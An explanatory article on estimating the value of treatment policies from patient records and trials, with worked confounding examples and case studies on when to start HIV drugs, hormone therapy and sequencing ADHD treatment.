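# Learning treatment policies from patients without experimenting dangerously on them

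## The problem of learning how to treat from people already treated

A treatment policy is a rule that says which treatment a patient should get next, given everything recorded about that patient so far. "Policy" is the machine-learning term; statisticians call such a rule a dynamic treatment regime. Doctors already follow policies, some written down and some not. In the early 2000s the statisticians Susan Murphy and James Robins pioneered methods for finding the best policy from data. The data may come from the records of patients whom doctors treated as they saw fit, or from experiments that assign treatments at random. Studying records puts no patient at extra risk, but the answer can be wrong in ways that nobody can detect. Experiments give more reliable answers, but some of the patients in them get the worse treatment.

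Treatment for high blood pressure is an everyday example. Under Resolve to Save Lives' *Hypertension Management Protocol* (2025), a one-page chart for clinics, most adults whose pressure stays at 140/90 or above start on 5 mg a day of the drug amlodipine. The clinic measures their pressure again one to four weeks later. If it is still high, the dose goes up to 10 mg, and if it is still high at the next review, the patient adds a second drug, losartan. The treatment at the third visit therefore depends on how the patient's pressure responded to the first two steps. The *Hypertension Treatment Protocol* from Delhi's Directorate General of Health Services also starts with 5 mg of amlodipine, but a patient whose pressure is still high after 30 days stays on that dose and adds a different second drug, telmisartan. Two patients with identical histories therefore get different next steps if their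 clinics follow different protocols.

### What a policy is worth

The usual measure for comparing the two charts is the value of a policy, which is the average outcome patients would have if everyone followed it. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) formally defines a policy *d* as a sequence of functions, one for each decision. Each function takes the patient's measurements and past treatments up to that point and returns a single treatment. If *Y\*(d)* is the outcome a patient would have under *d*, the value of *d* is E[*Y\*(d)*], the mean of that outcome over the population. The optimal policy is the one with the best value.

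A patient's record shows what happened under the treatment given, but not what would have happened under another. A patient in Delhi who added telmisartan at the second visit has one recorded blood pressure at the third, and no record shows what it would have been on a double dose of amlodipine instead. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) distinguishes questions about the actual world, such as the risk among people who got a treatment, from "what if" questions, such as the risk if everybody had got it. The value of a policy is a "what if" quantity. The one exception is the value of the doctors' policy, meaning the pattern of decisions that produced the records, because the records contain its results. Researchers have to work out the value of a learned policy, the new rule that an algorithm proposes, from patients whom doctors treated by a different rule.

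Simple comparisons of treated and untreated patients usually fail to show whether a treatment works, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who die more often. The treatment then looks useless or harmful. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Severely ill patients may receive intravenous fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse, so a careless analysis will associate early fluids with bad outcomes.

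### A treatment that helps and looks harmful

An invented hospital with 200 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly, shows how large the distortion can be.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Mortality | Untreated | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (100) | 80 | 32 | 40% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Mild (100) | 20 | 1 | 5% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| All (200) | 100 | 33 | 33% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

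Treatment lowered mortality from 60% to 40% among severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% among mildly ill ones. The bottom row still makes treatment look harmful, with 33% of treated patients dying compared with 20% of untreated patients, because four-fifths of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with one-fifth of the untreated.

Standardisation corrects for this by averaging the mortality in the two severity groups, weighted by each group's share of the whole population, here one half each. If everyone had been treated, mortality would have been 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If nobody had, it would have been 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. These are the values of two simple policies, and the same calculation works for others. Treating only the severe patients, for example, gives 25%. Mortality under the doctors' own policy was observed directly, as 53 of the 200 patients died,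 or 26.5%. Treating everyone would have meant 45 deaths, eight fewer.

A doctor who trusted the bottom row would stop treating. Hernán and Robins imagine the same mistake with aspirin. Suppose aspirin halves five-year mortality, but doctors prescribe it mostly to people at high risk, so those who take it die at 1.5 times the rate of those who do not. They write that a physician who withholds aspirin because of the 1.5 ratio "will be sued for malpractice".

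The blood-pressure charts are more complicated than the hospital case because they involve several decisions in a row. A patient's condition at the second visit is partly the result of the first treatment, so statisticians have to reweight patients over time instead of sorting them once into severe and mild.

### What has to be true of the records

The figures of 22.5% and 35% are correct only if, among other conditions, the records contain every cause of both treatment and outcome. If the hospital had never recorded severity, an analyst would have only the bottom row and could not tell from it that anything was missing. Even when severity is recorded, another cause may be missing. In an example from Hernán and Robins, surgeons prefer to transplant hearts into non-smokers, and the investigators don't know this. Within each severity group, the treated patients would then be healthier to begin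 with, and the transplant would look better than it is. No test can rule this out, however many variables the analyst includes, because the test would require knowing how the untreated patients would have fared with treatment. Such gaps in the records are common. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, lists lifestyle, disease severity, over-the-counter medicines and whether patients took their drugs among the things that routine data may record incompletely.

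Measuring severity badly can bias a study nearly as much as not measuring it. Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, simulated thousands of patients on ventilators and a hypothetical treatment that went more often to those likelier to die. They set the treatment's true effect themselves, so they could count how often a study got it wrong. Each simulated study corrected for severity with a risk score, and they varied the score's accuracy, defined as the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). With an accuracy of 0.70 and mild confounding, about half of the studies with 1,000 patients found statistically significant harm from a treatment that had no effect. The share rose to nearly 90% when low-risk patients got the treatment 15% of the time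 and high-risk patients 85%, which is not far from the split in the invented hospital.

Larger studies did worse. With 10,000 patients, false findings of harm rose quickly to 100% as the score became less accurate. Adding patients reduces random error but not bias, so the wrong answer looks more certain. A score with an accuracy of 0.76 generally protected against the error in this population, but the threshold rose to 0.85 in large, strongly confounded studies of a population where most patients would clearly live and a few would clearly die. In real records, nobody knows the true effect, so the result cannot be checked against it.

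Another condition is overlap. If the policy recommends a treatment for a patient, doctors must sometimes have given that treatment to similar patients. In the invented hospital, 20 severe patients went untreated and 12 of them died, which is the only evidence of what happens to severe patients without treatment. If the doctors had instead treated all 100 severe patients and 40 had died, the analyst could still work out the value of treating everyone (22.5%) and of treating only the severe (25%). But the value of treating no one would be 5% plus half the unknown death rate of untreated severe patients, so it could be anything from 5% to 55%. The data would fit a treatment that kills many severe patients as well as one that saves a third of them.

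A statistical model will fill the empty cell, but only by extrapolating from the mild patients. Treatment halved their mortality, from 10% to 5%. If it also halved mortality among severe patients, 80% of them would have died untreated. If it instead lowered their mortality by the same five percentage points, 45% would have died untreated. Both models fit every recorded patient equally well, and the figure in the original table was 60%. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) reasonably describes this sort of extrapolation as guessing.

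Some of these gaps are permanent. *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) gives the example of heart failure, which rules out the anti-inflammatory painkillers known as NSAIDs. Where doctors follow that rule, no number of records will show how such patients would do on NSAIDs. Other gaps arise by chance in small groups, and more data can close them. Analysts can look for missing overlap by counting the patients in each cell, though most cells will hold very few patients once there are dozens of variables. They cannot detect unmeasured causes this way.

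A learning algorithm may give odd advice where overlap is missing. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) discusses an algorithm that learned from sepsis records and recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, severely ill patients received aggressive treatment and scored badly on organ function, which lowered the algorithm's reward. The records included no severely ill patients who went without treatment, so the algorithm could not learn that this might be worse.

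The recorded treatment also has to be one definite thing. Suppose it is an operation, and the hospital's most experienced surgeons took the severe cases. The 40% mortality then describes severe patients treated by those surgeons, and a hospital that operated on everyone with whichever surgeon was on duty should expect a worse result. Records can also leave it unclear whether a patient was treated at all. As Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, an entry may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not that the patient received it. Wang and Tom add the assumption that one patient's treatment does not change another's outcome, which most analyses take for granted but which can fail for vaccines.

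### What randomisation buys, and who pays

Randomisation secures these conditions by design. If a fair coin had decided each of the 200 patients' treatment, each arm would have had about 50 severe and 50 mild cases, and the expected mortality would have been 22.5% with treatment and 35% without. The crude comparison would have been right even if nobody had recorded severity. Randomisation also balances smoking, frailty and causes that no one has thought of, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. Every patient has some chance of either treatment, so there is overlap, and a written protocol defines the treatment. Real trials fall short when patients drop out or do not take the treatment they were assigned.

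A trial can randomise without a fair coin. One that drew lots to treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones could have produced the table above, and standardisation would give the same 22.5% and 35%. The only difference is that investigators who drew the lots would know that nothing besides severity and luck determined who got treatment, while investigators with hospital records have to assume it, along with the other assumptions. Hernán and Robins call such assumptions "often heroic".

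Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that seeks the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. In its basic form, the learner finds that sequence by trial and error. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the learner cannot always take the action that looks best so far, because it may not have tried a better one. Trying the other actions is called exploration. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and, with some small probability, a random one. The proof that Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, finds the best policy assumes that the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often.

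Trying every action in every situation does no harm in a computer game, but on a hospital ward it includes leaving severe patients untreated. If the learner had two actions and picked one at random 10% of the time, 5% of severe patients would go untreated long after it had learned that treating them was better. At the mortality rates in the table, that would mean ten extra deaths in every 1,000 severe patients. A real set of actions would also include doses that no doctor would consider. Most work in medicine therefore uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of past records and tries nothing new, so all the conditions on records apply again. Some offline methods keep the learned policy close to what the data cover, but Zhao writes that these methods "cannot repair unidentified causal effects".

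A randomised trial also exposes people to the worse treatment. If the invented hospital assigned treatment by tossing a fair coin, it should expect 57 or 58 deaths among its 200 patients, against 53 under the doctors' policy, because the doctors were already steering treatment towards those who gained most from it. If the result persuaded them to treat everyone, 45 of the next 200 patients would die. Participants therefore take on risk for the benefit of later patients, which medicine permits only within limits that free exploration ignores. Experts must be in equipoise, meaning that they are really uncertain which treatment is better, though doctors have disagreed sharply over how much doubt is enough. Patients, or the parents of a child, must give informed consent by agreeing to take part after hearing the risks, but what they need to be told is disputed when both treatments are already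 ordinary care. An ethics committee, a panel that reviews research on people, must approve the plan before the first patient enters.

Even within those limits, many trials never happen. Hernán and Robins observe that a committee would be very unlikely to let researchers assign scarce donor hearts at random. A trial that did go ahead would take years, and doctors would still have to choose treatments in the meantime. Very large numbers of patient records already exist. But if a policy learned from them is wrong, it harms the patients who later get the wrong treatment, none of whom agreed to an experiment. This risk is smallest when the new policy differs little from the old one, because many past patients will have received exactly the treatment it recommends. For that reason, Gottesman and colleagues expect learning from records to be most reliable for refining existing practice, and less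 reliable for discovering new treatments.

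## When to start HIV drugs: records first, then a trial

By the late 2000s doctors agreed that HIV drugs kept people alive, but they disagreed about when a patient who still felt well should start them. HIV destroys CD4 cells, white blood cells that direct the immune response, so doctors track the infection by counting these cells in a cubic millimetre of blood. Most healthy adults have more than 500. Patients with fewer than about 200 become prone to the infections and cancers that define AIDS. Combination antiretroviral therapy, usually three drugs taken together, stops the virus multiplying and lets the count recover. It does not clear the virus from the body, so patients who start must expect to take drugs for life, with side effects and a risk that the virus becomes resistant.

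The policy to be chosen was the CD4 count at which to start treatment. *Effect of Early versus Deferred Antiretroviral Therapy for HIV on Survival* (Kitahata, Gange and colleagues, 2009) describes how the advice changed. In 1996 guidelines recommended treatment for everyone with a count below 500. Worries about resistance, missed doses and toxicity then led to later starts, and by 2008 the usual threshold was 350. No large trial had compared starting above 350 with waiting. Three research groups looked for the answer in clinic records between 2009 and 2011, and two randomised trials reported in 2015, so the findings from records can be checked against experiments. The question also concerned how to refine existing practice, where Gottesman and colleagues expected records to be most reliable.

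### Why adjusting for the CD4 count goes wrong

Ordinary adjustment, which compares early and late starters who have the same CD4 count, does not work here because the count at any visit is partly a result of earlier treatment as well as a reason for the next treatment.

Suppose 2,000 patients have the same count at a first visit. Doctors treat 1,000 of them at once and leave the rest untreated, for reasons unrelated to their health. A year later, 200 of the treated patients have a low count, compared with 600 of the untreated. The treated patients all stay on treatment. Doctors now start treating 90% of the untreated patients with a low count and 10% of those with a high one. The table shows the deaths over the next five years.

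| First visit | Count at second visit | After second visit | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Low | Treated | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Treated | High | Treated | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Untreated | Low | Treated | 540 | 108 | 20% |
| Untreated | Low | Untreated | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Untreated | High | Treated | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Untreated | High | Untreated | 360 | 36 | 10% |

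If an analyst ignores the second count, confounding by indication makes treatment look harmful, as it did in the invented hospital. Among the 1,000 patients who were untreated at first, 19% of those who started at the second visit died (110 of 580), compared with 14% of those who never started (60 of 420).

An analyst who adjusts for the second count makes a different mistake and misses the harm done by waiting a year. Mortality was 20% among patients whose second count was low and 5% among those whose second count was high, whether they started at the first visit or the second. Overall, 8% of the early starters died. If everyone had started at the second visit instead, 60% would have had a low count by then, and mortality would have been 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%, or six more deaths per hundred patients. Early treatment prevented those deaths by keeping the count up, and comparing patients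 with equal counts leaves out that benefit.

So the analyst must adjust for the second count when judging the second decision, but must not when judging the first. An ordinary regression that contains both treatments and the count cannot do both. Unrecorded frailty can also bias the comparison. Patients whose count is low despite a year of treatment may be frailer than patients whose count is low because they weren't treated, and comparing the two groups would then make early treatment look worse than it is.

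### Robins's two remedies

James Robins published a way out in 1986, called the g-formula. It works through a policy in the order in which things happen to a patient. The analyst takes the patients as they are at the first visit and applies the policy to them. The records then show how counts turned out among similar patients who got that treatment. The analyst applies the policy again, to each of those counts, and looks up mortality among patients with that whole history. The last step is to average over all the paths, weighting each by how often it would occur under the policy. For two visits this gives

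E[*Y\*(d)*] = Σ E[*Y* | *l*₀, *a*₀, *l*₁, *a*₁] × P(*l*₁ | *l*₀, *a*₀) × P(*l*₀)

where *l*₀ and *l*₁ are the patient's measurements at the two visits, *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the treatments that policy *d* picks, and the sum runs over all values of *l*₀ and *l*₁. The standardisation in the hospital example was the same calculation with one decision.

The middle term, P(*l*₁ | *l*₀, *a*₀), is important because it gives each policy the counts that policy would produce. Starting at once leads to low counts in 20% of patients, so mortality is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. Waiting and then treating only patients with low counts gives 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%. Never treating gives 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%. With a dozen visits and many measurements, most paths contain no patients, so analysts fit a statistical model for every term and use the models to simulate patients. An error in one model feeds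 into the next.

Inverse-probability weighting, also due to Robins, needs a model only of what the doctors did. The analyst estimates how likely each patient was to receive the treatments on record, given the history at each visit, and weights the patient by one over that probability:

*W* = 1 / [P(*a*₀ | *l*₀) × P(*a*₁ | *l*₀, *a*₀, *l*₁)]

The value of a policy is then the average of *F* × *W* × *Y* over all patients, where *F* is 1 if the patient's treatment matched the policy at both visits and 0 otherwise. Machine-learning researchers call this importance sampling.

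In the example, 900 patients followed the policy of waiting until the count was low: 540 had low counts and started treatment, and 360 had high counts and did not. Each had a 0.5 chance of going untreated at the first visit and a 0.9 chance of the recorded decision at the second, so each gets a weight of 1/0.45, or about 2.2. With these weights, the 900 represent all 2,000 patients, and their 144 deaths become 320, which is 16% again. The estimate for never treating is also correct, at 28%, but it depends on the 60 patients who had low counts and stayed untreated. Each has a weight of 20, so together they represent 1,200 people, and three or four more or fewer deaths among them would move the estimate by several percentage points.

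Both remedies rest on the same conditions as in the invented hospital, no unmeasured causes and enough overlap, but now at every visit.

The difference can be large in real data. In 2000 Hernán, Brumback and Robins applied weighting to a cohort of American men with HIV, some of whom took zidovudine, the first HIV drug. Men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of men off it. Adjusting for how ill the men were at the start of the study brought the ratio down to 2.3. Weighting for how their illness changed afterwards brought it to 0.7, so the drug appeared to lower mortality by about 30%.

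### Copying patients into every rule they fit

Starting rules are also difficult to compare because a patient's record may fit several of them for a long time. A woman with a CD4 count of 620 who takes no drugs is following both "start when the count first falls below 500" and "start when the count first falls below 350". If she dies at this point, her record gives no reason to attribute her death to one rule rather than the other.

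Sorting patients by when they eventually started treatment makes waiting look safer than it is. Patients must survive until their count reaches 350 to be in the group that started at 350, so that group has no early deaths. Analysts avoid this by making a copy of each patient for every rule under comparison and starting the clock for all the copies on the same day. If the woman's count falls to 450 and she does not start within an agreed period, often some months, her copy under the 500 rule no longer follows that rule. The analyst then censors that copy, which means ignoring everything that happens to it afterwards, and keeps following her copy under the 350 rule. If she does start at 450, the analyst censors the 350 copy and keeps following the 500 copy.

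Censoring creates its own bias. Patients may start early because they feel unwell or because their count is dropping fast, and censoring their copies under the 350 rule makes the remaining copies look healthier than they should. Inverse-probability weights correct for this by giving extra weight to remaining copies that resemble the censored ones.

Hernán and Robins call the wider approach target trial emulation. Before analysing the data, the analyst writes the protocol of a randomised trial that would answer the question. It specifies who may enter, which policies are compared, when follow-up begins, which outcomes are measured and how they are analysed. The analyst then follows the protocol as closely as the records allow, using weights in place of random assignment. Writing the protocol does not correct for missing variables, but it prevents the analyst from assigning patients to groups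 based on what happened to them later, which would be impossible in a real trial.

### What the cohorts found

The three research groups used different versions of these methods. The table gives their main estimates. A ratio above 1 means that patients who waited did worse. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data.

| Study | Waiting until | Compared with starting at | Death | AIDS or death |
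|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitahata and colleagues | 350 or below | 351–500 | 1.69 (1.26–2.26) | not reported |
| Kitahata and colleagues | 500 or below | above 500 | 1.94 (1.37–2.79) | not reported |
| Consortium of 18 cohorts | 251–350 | 351–450 | 1.13 (0.80–1.60) | 1.28 (1.04–1.57) |
| Consortium of 18 cohorts | 351–450 | 451–550 | 0.93 (0.60–1.44) | 0.99 (0.76–1.29) |
| HIV-CAUSAL | 350 | 500 | 1.01 (0.84–1.22) | 1.38 (1.23–1.56) |

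The most dramatic figures came from NA-ACCORD, a collaboration of research groups in the United States and Canada. Kitahata and colleagues studied 17,517 of its patients who had no symptoms and had never taken HIV drugs. They divided the patients into two ranges of CD4 count and, within each, compared those who started treatment within six months with those who deferred it. About a quarter started early in each range. The researchers counted an early starter's months before treatment as time spent waiting, so that the early group got no credit for surviving until treatment began. They also used weights to correct for censoring.

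The raw percentages in this study favor waiting. Among patients with counts above 500, 5.1% of the early starters died (113 of 2,220), compared with 2.9% of those who deferred (198 of 6,935). One review, *When to start antiretroviral therapy*, swapped these two percentages. The comparison isn't fair, because the early starters were followed for a median of 3.7 years and the other group for 1.7. Still, the estimate that waiting nearly doubled mortality comes from the adjustment and weighting, so believing it requires trusting those methods.

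The result became less certain when Kitahata and colleagues adjusted for a history of injecting drugs. The ratio fell from 1.69 to 1.28, and the confidence interval (0.85 to 1.93) then included no effect. They had calculated that an unmeasured factor would need to quadruple both the risk of death and the odds of deferring treatment to do that much. Drug use raised mortality by only 64%, and 20% of those who deferred had a history of it, compared with 15% of early starters. A difference of that size should shift the ratio by about 3%, so most of the fall probably has some other cause, such as gaps in the drug-use data. When they left out patients who had injected drugs, the ratio was 1.66. The estimate for CD4 counts above 500 also held up better.

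The second group, a consortium of 18 cohort studies in Europe and North America, had 24,444 patients whose records began when they started treatment, so the data left out anyone who died while waiting for it. To correct for this, the researchers used records of 21,247 patients from 1989 to 1995, before combination therapy existed, to estimate how long a patient would wait for the count to fall and how many would develop AIDS or die in the meantime. They found that waiting until the count was below 350 did harm. They saw no benefit from starting earlier when the count was above 450, and they recommended 350 as the minimum threshold.

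HIV-CAUSAL, which combined European clinics with the US Veterans Health Administration, came closest to the full copying method. *When to initiate combined antiretroviral therapy to reduce mortality and AIDS-defining illness* (Cain, Logan and colleagues, 2011) began with 20,971 people whose counts were at least 500 and analysed the 8,392 whose counts later fell below that. Starting at 350 instead of 500 raised the rate of AIDS or death by 38% but made no visible difference to deaths alone. Everyone in the analysis had already dropped below 500, so it could not show whether people with higher counts should start at once.

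The cohorts therefore agreed that waiting until counts fell below 350 was bad, and two of them found that it led to more AIDS. They disagreed about mortality, with estimates for roughly similar delays ranging from no effect to a 69% increase, and about patients with counts above 500, for whom only NA-ACCORD found a large benefit from starting. A doctor in 2011 could not tell from the records which estimates were right. In an editorial accompanying the NA-ACCORD results, quoted by the HIV information service i-Base, Sax and Baden wrote that the data "do not provide definitive proof" that everyone should start. They called for a randomised trial.

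### Two trials

One such trial, START, began in 2009. Investigators at 215 sites in 35 countries enrolled 4,685 adults with CD4 counts above 500 and randomly assigned them to start treatment immediately or to wait until the count fell to 350, AIDS developed or another reason for treatment arose, such as pregnancy. In *Initiation of Antiretroviral Therapy in Early Asymptomatic HIV Infection*, the INSIGHT START Study Group (2015) counted serious AIDS-related illness, other serious disease such as cancer and heart attacks, and death from any cause. A committee that did not know which treatment plan each patient had been assigned reviewed every event.

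In May 2015, after about 60% of the planned events had occurred, an independent monitoring board reviewed the interim results and judged that the trial had answered its question. It recommended offering treatment to everyone who was still waiting. Over an average of three years, 42 people in the immediate group had had one of these events, compared with 96 in the deferred group, a hazard ratio of 0.43 (0.30 to 0.62). Serious AIDS-related events were 72% lower in the immediate group, and the others were 39% lower. The absolute difference was small, roughly one extra event for every 130 people who waited a year. More than half of the events in the deferred group occurred in people whose latest count was still above 500, too high to need drugs under the old guidelines. Potentially life-threatening problems not due to AIDS affected 73 patients in each group.

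Many people in the deferred group started treatment earlier than the protocol intended. By the end, 48% of them had started, at a median count of 408. This made the two groups more alike, so the trial probably understated the harm of waiting until the count fell to 350.

The TEMPRANO trial ran in nine clinics in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, from 2008 to 2015. Its investigators analysed 2,056 adults with CD4 counts below 800 who did not yet qualify for treatment under World Health Organization guidelines. They randomly assigned each patient to early or deferred HIV drugs, and separately to six months of isoniazid, which prevents tuberculosis, or no isoniazid. Within 30 months, 6.6% of the early group and 11.4% of the deferred group had died or developed a severe HIV-related illness, most often tuberculosis. The hazard ratio was 0.56 (0.41 to 0.76), and it was also 0.56 among the 849 patients who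 began with counts of 500 or more. Other severe medical events were about two and a half times as common with early treatment in the first six months, but about half as common after that. The WHO raised its treatment threshold twice during the trial, and the investigators changed the deferral rule to match.

The two trials settled the practical question of when to start treatment. The START investigators concluded that doctors should recommend treatment to everyone with HIV, whatever their CD4 count. The Southern African HIV Clinicians Society, which had published adult antiretroviral therapy guidelines in December 2014, updated them because of the two trials' results.

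The trials' main ratios, inverted to measure the harm of waiting, are 2.3 for START and 1.8 for TEMPRANO. They support HIV-CAUSAL's finding that waiting until 350 leads to more AIDS or death, although both are larger than its ratio of 1.38. They also support NA-ACCORD's conclusion that people with counts above 500 benefit, which the results from the consortium of 18 cohorts had given no reason to expect. The trials' results on deaths alone were largely inconclusive. In START, 12 people died in the immediate group and 21 in the deferred group, which gives a ratio for waiting of 1.7, with an interval from about 0.9 to 3.6. That range includes both NA-ACCORD's 1.94 and HIV-CAUSAL's 1.01.

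These comparisons are rough because the studies addressed somewhat different questions. START counted heart disease and cancer as well as AIDS, and its patients began with a median count of 651, while the consortium compared neighbouring ranges only 100 cells wide. *Effect Estimates in Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* (Lodi, Phillips and colleagues, 2019), with contributors from both the START and HIV-CAUSAL teams, proposed first giving the trial and the cohort the same entry criteria, policies, outcomes and follow-up, then analysing both in the same way, and only then asking whether any remaining difference comes from the lack of randomisation.

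The 2,359 people in START's deferred group bore the risk of the experiment, and they had 54 more serious events than the immediate group. All of them had given written consent, and most guidelines in 2009 advised waiting. Some guidelines changed during the trial, but the investigators kept the deferred group because they considered the new evidence too limited. They could hardly have begun the trial if they had treated NA-ACCORD's result as settled.

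### Why the records did fairly well

The HIV cohort studies found the correct direction of early treatment's effect on AIDS, and no later experiment showed that following their findings had hurt people. It helped that the main reason for starting treatment was the CD4 count, which clinics regularly measured and recorded. Practice also varied enough for researchers to find similar people who did and did not start, since about a quarter of NA-ACCORD's patients in each CD4 range started early.

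There was also essentially one decision to study, when to start the drugs, because patients who start are supposed to stay on them. A policy then reduces to a starting threshold and a treatment history to a starting date, so many records will fit any given policy. If a policy instead involves ten decisions, and doctors' choices match each one half the time, only about one record in a thousand follows it to the end, and the weights on those records become enormous.

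Hormone therapy after the menopause also involves one main decision, but there the records were a much worse guide. Doctors prescribed it for hot flushes and to prevent bone loss, and in the United States prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes how a series of cohort studies also suggested that it protected the heart. A 1998 meta-analysis of these studies found that women taking oestrogen with a progestin had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease than women who did not (a ratio of 0.66). In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to this combination or a placebo, reported that the treatment raised the risk by 29% (a ratio of 1.29, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.63).

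Many researchers blamed confounding, since women who took hormones tended to be healthier and better off. But the cohort studies had also typically compared women currently taking hormones with women who had never taken them. If hormones do harm soon after a woman starts them, most current users have already come through the dangerous period. In 2008 Hernán, Robins and colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the cohorts that had suggested protection, as a series of imitation trials. Each compared women who had just started the combined treatment with women who had not, and followed both groups from that point, even if they later stopped or started treatment. The ratio was 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up and 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years.

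The reanalysis closed much of the gap between cohort and trial using the same women and no new measurements of their health. The intervals are wide, but the result suggests that the older analyses went wrong mainly in choosing when follow-up should begin. Hernán and his colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to length of follow-up and to how long ago the women had reached menopause. The second explanation fits with *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, which covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies. Women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease than those in the observational studies. The pooled observational studies still showed fewer heart attacks among hormone users, with a ratio of 0.79, while both kinds of study showed more blood clots in the veins.

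Two examples are too few to tell how often such imitations succeed. In 2023 the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative published its attempts to reproduce 32 randomised drug trials from US insurance claims. The correlation between the trials' results and the imitations' was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely, and 0.53 for the other 16, where the claims data lacked something important about the trial's design or measurements. The researchers made this division only after seeing the results, so the 0.93 may be somewhat too high.

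## Treating childhood ADHD: randomising each step of care

Starting HIV drugs is essentially one decision, but treating a child with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which affects 5–10% of school-age children, takes at least two: which treatment to try first, and what to do if it doesn't help enough. Doctors can prescribe a stimulant such as methylphenidate or offer behavioural treatment, which trains parents and teachers to set clear rules and reward the child for keeping them. Many studies had found that each works in the short term. But when Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues wrote *Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD* (2016), they knew of none that had systematically compared the order in which to use them. American professional bodies disagreed: child psychiatrists' guidelines recommended medication first, while a working group of psychologists recommended behavioural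 treatment first.

Pelham and colleagues used a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART. Investigators randomly assign patients to a first treatment, check how they respond, and then randomly assign some or all of them again, whereas an ordinary trial randomises each patient only once. The options at the second step can depend on the patient's response to the first.

### Two coin tosses in a school year

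The investigators recruited 152 children aged 5 to 12 and treated them for one school year. Half started on a low dose of methylphenidate, usually 10 mg a day, which covered only school hours. For the other half, parents attended eight weekly group classes, and a case manager met the child's teacher three times to set up a daily report card. The card recorded whether the child had met a few personal goals, such as finishing work or following instructions, and parents rewarded good days at home.

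After eight weeks, and then every month, parents and teachers rated whether the child needed more treatment. At school, a child normally counted as a non-responder if the teacher reported continuing problems and the child consistently met fewer than 75% of the goals. At home, the parents' rating was enough. Two clinicians who did not know the child's first treatment also had to agree. The investigators then randomly assigned non-responders either to get more of the same treatment or to have the other treatment added. Responders continued their first treatment, but they also entered the second randomisation if they got worse later in the year.

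The trial therefore contained four policies, two for each starting treatment. A child who responded to behavioural treatment fits both policies that begin with it, just as one HIV patient's record could fit several starting rules. To estimate the value of each policy, the investigators gave responders a weight of 2 and non-responders a weight of 4, because a responder had a one-in-two chance of following any given policy and a non-responder one in four. These are inverse-probability weights like those in the HIV studies, except that the investigators didn't have to estimate the probabilities from doctors' behaviour.

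### Medication led early and lost by the end

In the classroom, 53% of the children who started on medication needed no further treatment all year, compared with 33% of those who started with behavioural treatment. If the trial had stopped at the first response, medication would have looked like the better first treatment.

The main outcome was how often children broke classroom rules, which independent observers counted during a 40-minute visit near the end of the year. Among the 146 children in the analysis, those who had started with behavioural treatment broke 8.4 rules an hour, and those who had started with medication broke 12.6. The table gives the results for the four policies. The costs per child, in 2013 dollars, come from *Comparative Cost Analysis of Sequential, Adaptive, Behavioral, Pharmacological, and Combined Treatments* (Page, Pelham and colleagues, 2016).

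| Start with | If response is poor | Rule violations per hour | Removals from class per year | Cost | Cost with parents' time and petrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Intensify it | 7.2 | 2.6 | $862 | $1,702 |
| Behavioural | Add medication | 9.3 | 0.9 | $1,060 | $1,710 |
| Medication | Raise the dose | 12.7 | 1.9 | $1,654 | $1,840 |
| Medication | Add behavioural | 14.3 | 5.5 | $1,683 | $2,151 |

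Pelham and colleagues judged it best to start with behavioural treatment and add medication if needed. That policy did well on most measures, including ratings of defiant behaviour, but intensifying the behavioural treatment instead led to fewer rule violations. Children on the medication-only policy had fewer disciplinary removals than children on the behavioural-only policy, although the difference could easily be chance. A later review, *Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, therefore oversimplifies the discipline results when it reports that the policies starting with behaviour therapy were best for reducing both disruptive behaviour and discipline referrals.

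Starting with medication and then adding behavioural treatment did worst on both counts, even though it used the same two treatments as the policy that Pelham and colleagues preferred. Parents' poor attendance at the classes probably explains this. When the classes came first, 69% of parents attended enough to count as adequately trained, compared with 11% when the classes came after medication. In that second group, 60% attended none. The trial did not randomise attendance, so it can't prove that low attendance caused the poor results. But a policy's value depends partly on what families do with the advice, and a doctor who prescribes medication first and classes later should expect similarly low attendance.

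The advantage of starting with behavioural treatment was also narrower than the main outcome suggests. Parents and teachers rated the children's ADHD symptoms almost identically whichever treatment came first. The report card rewarded behaviour such as following the teacher's instructions, which is close to what the observers counted.

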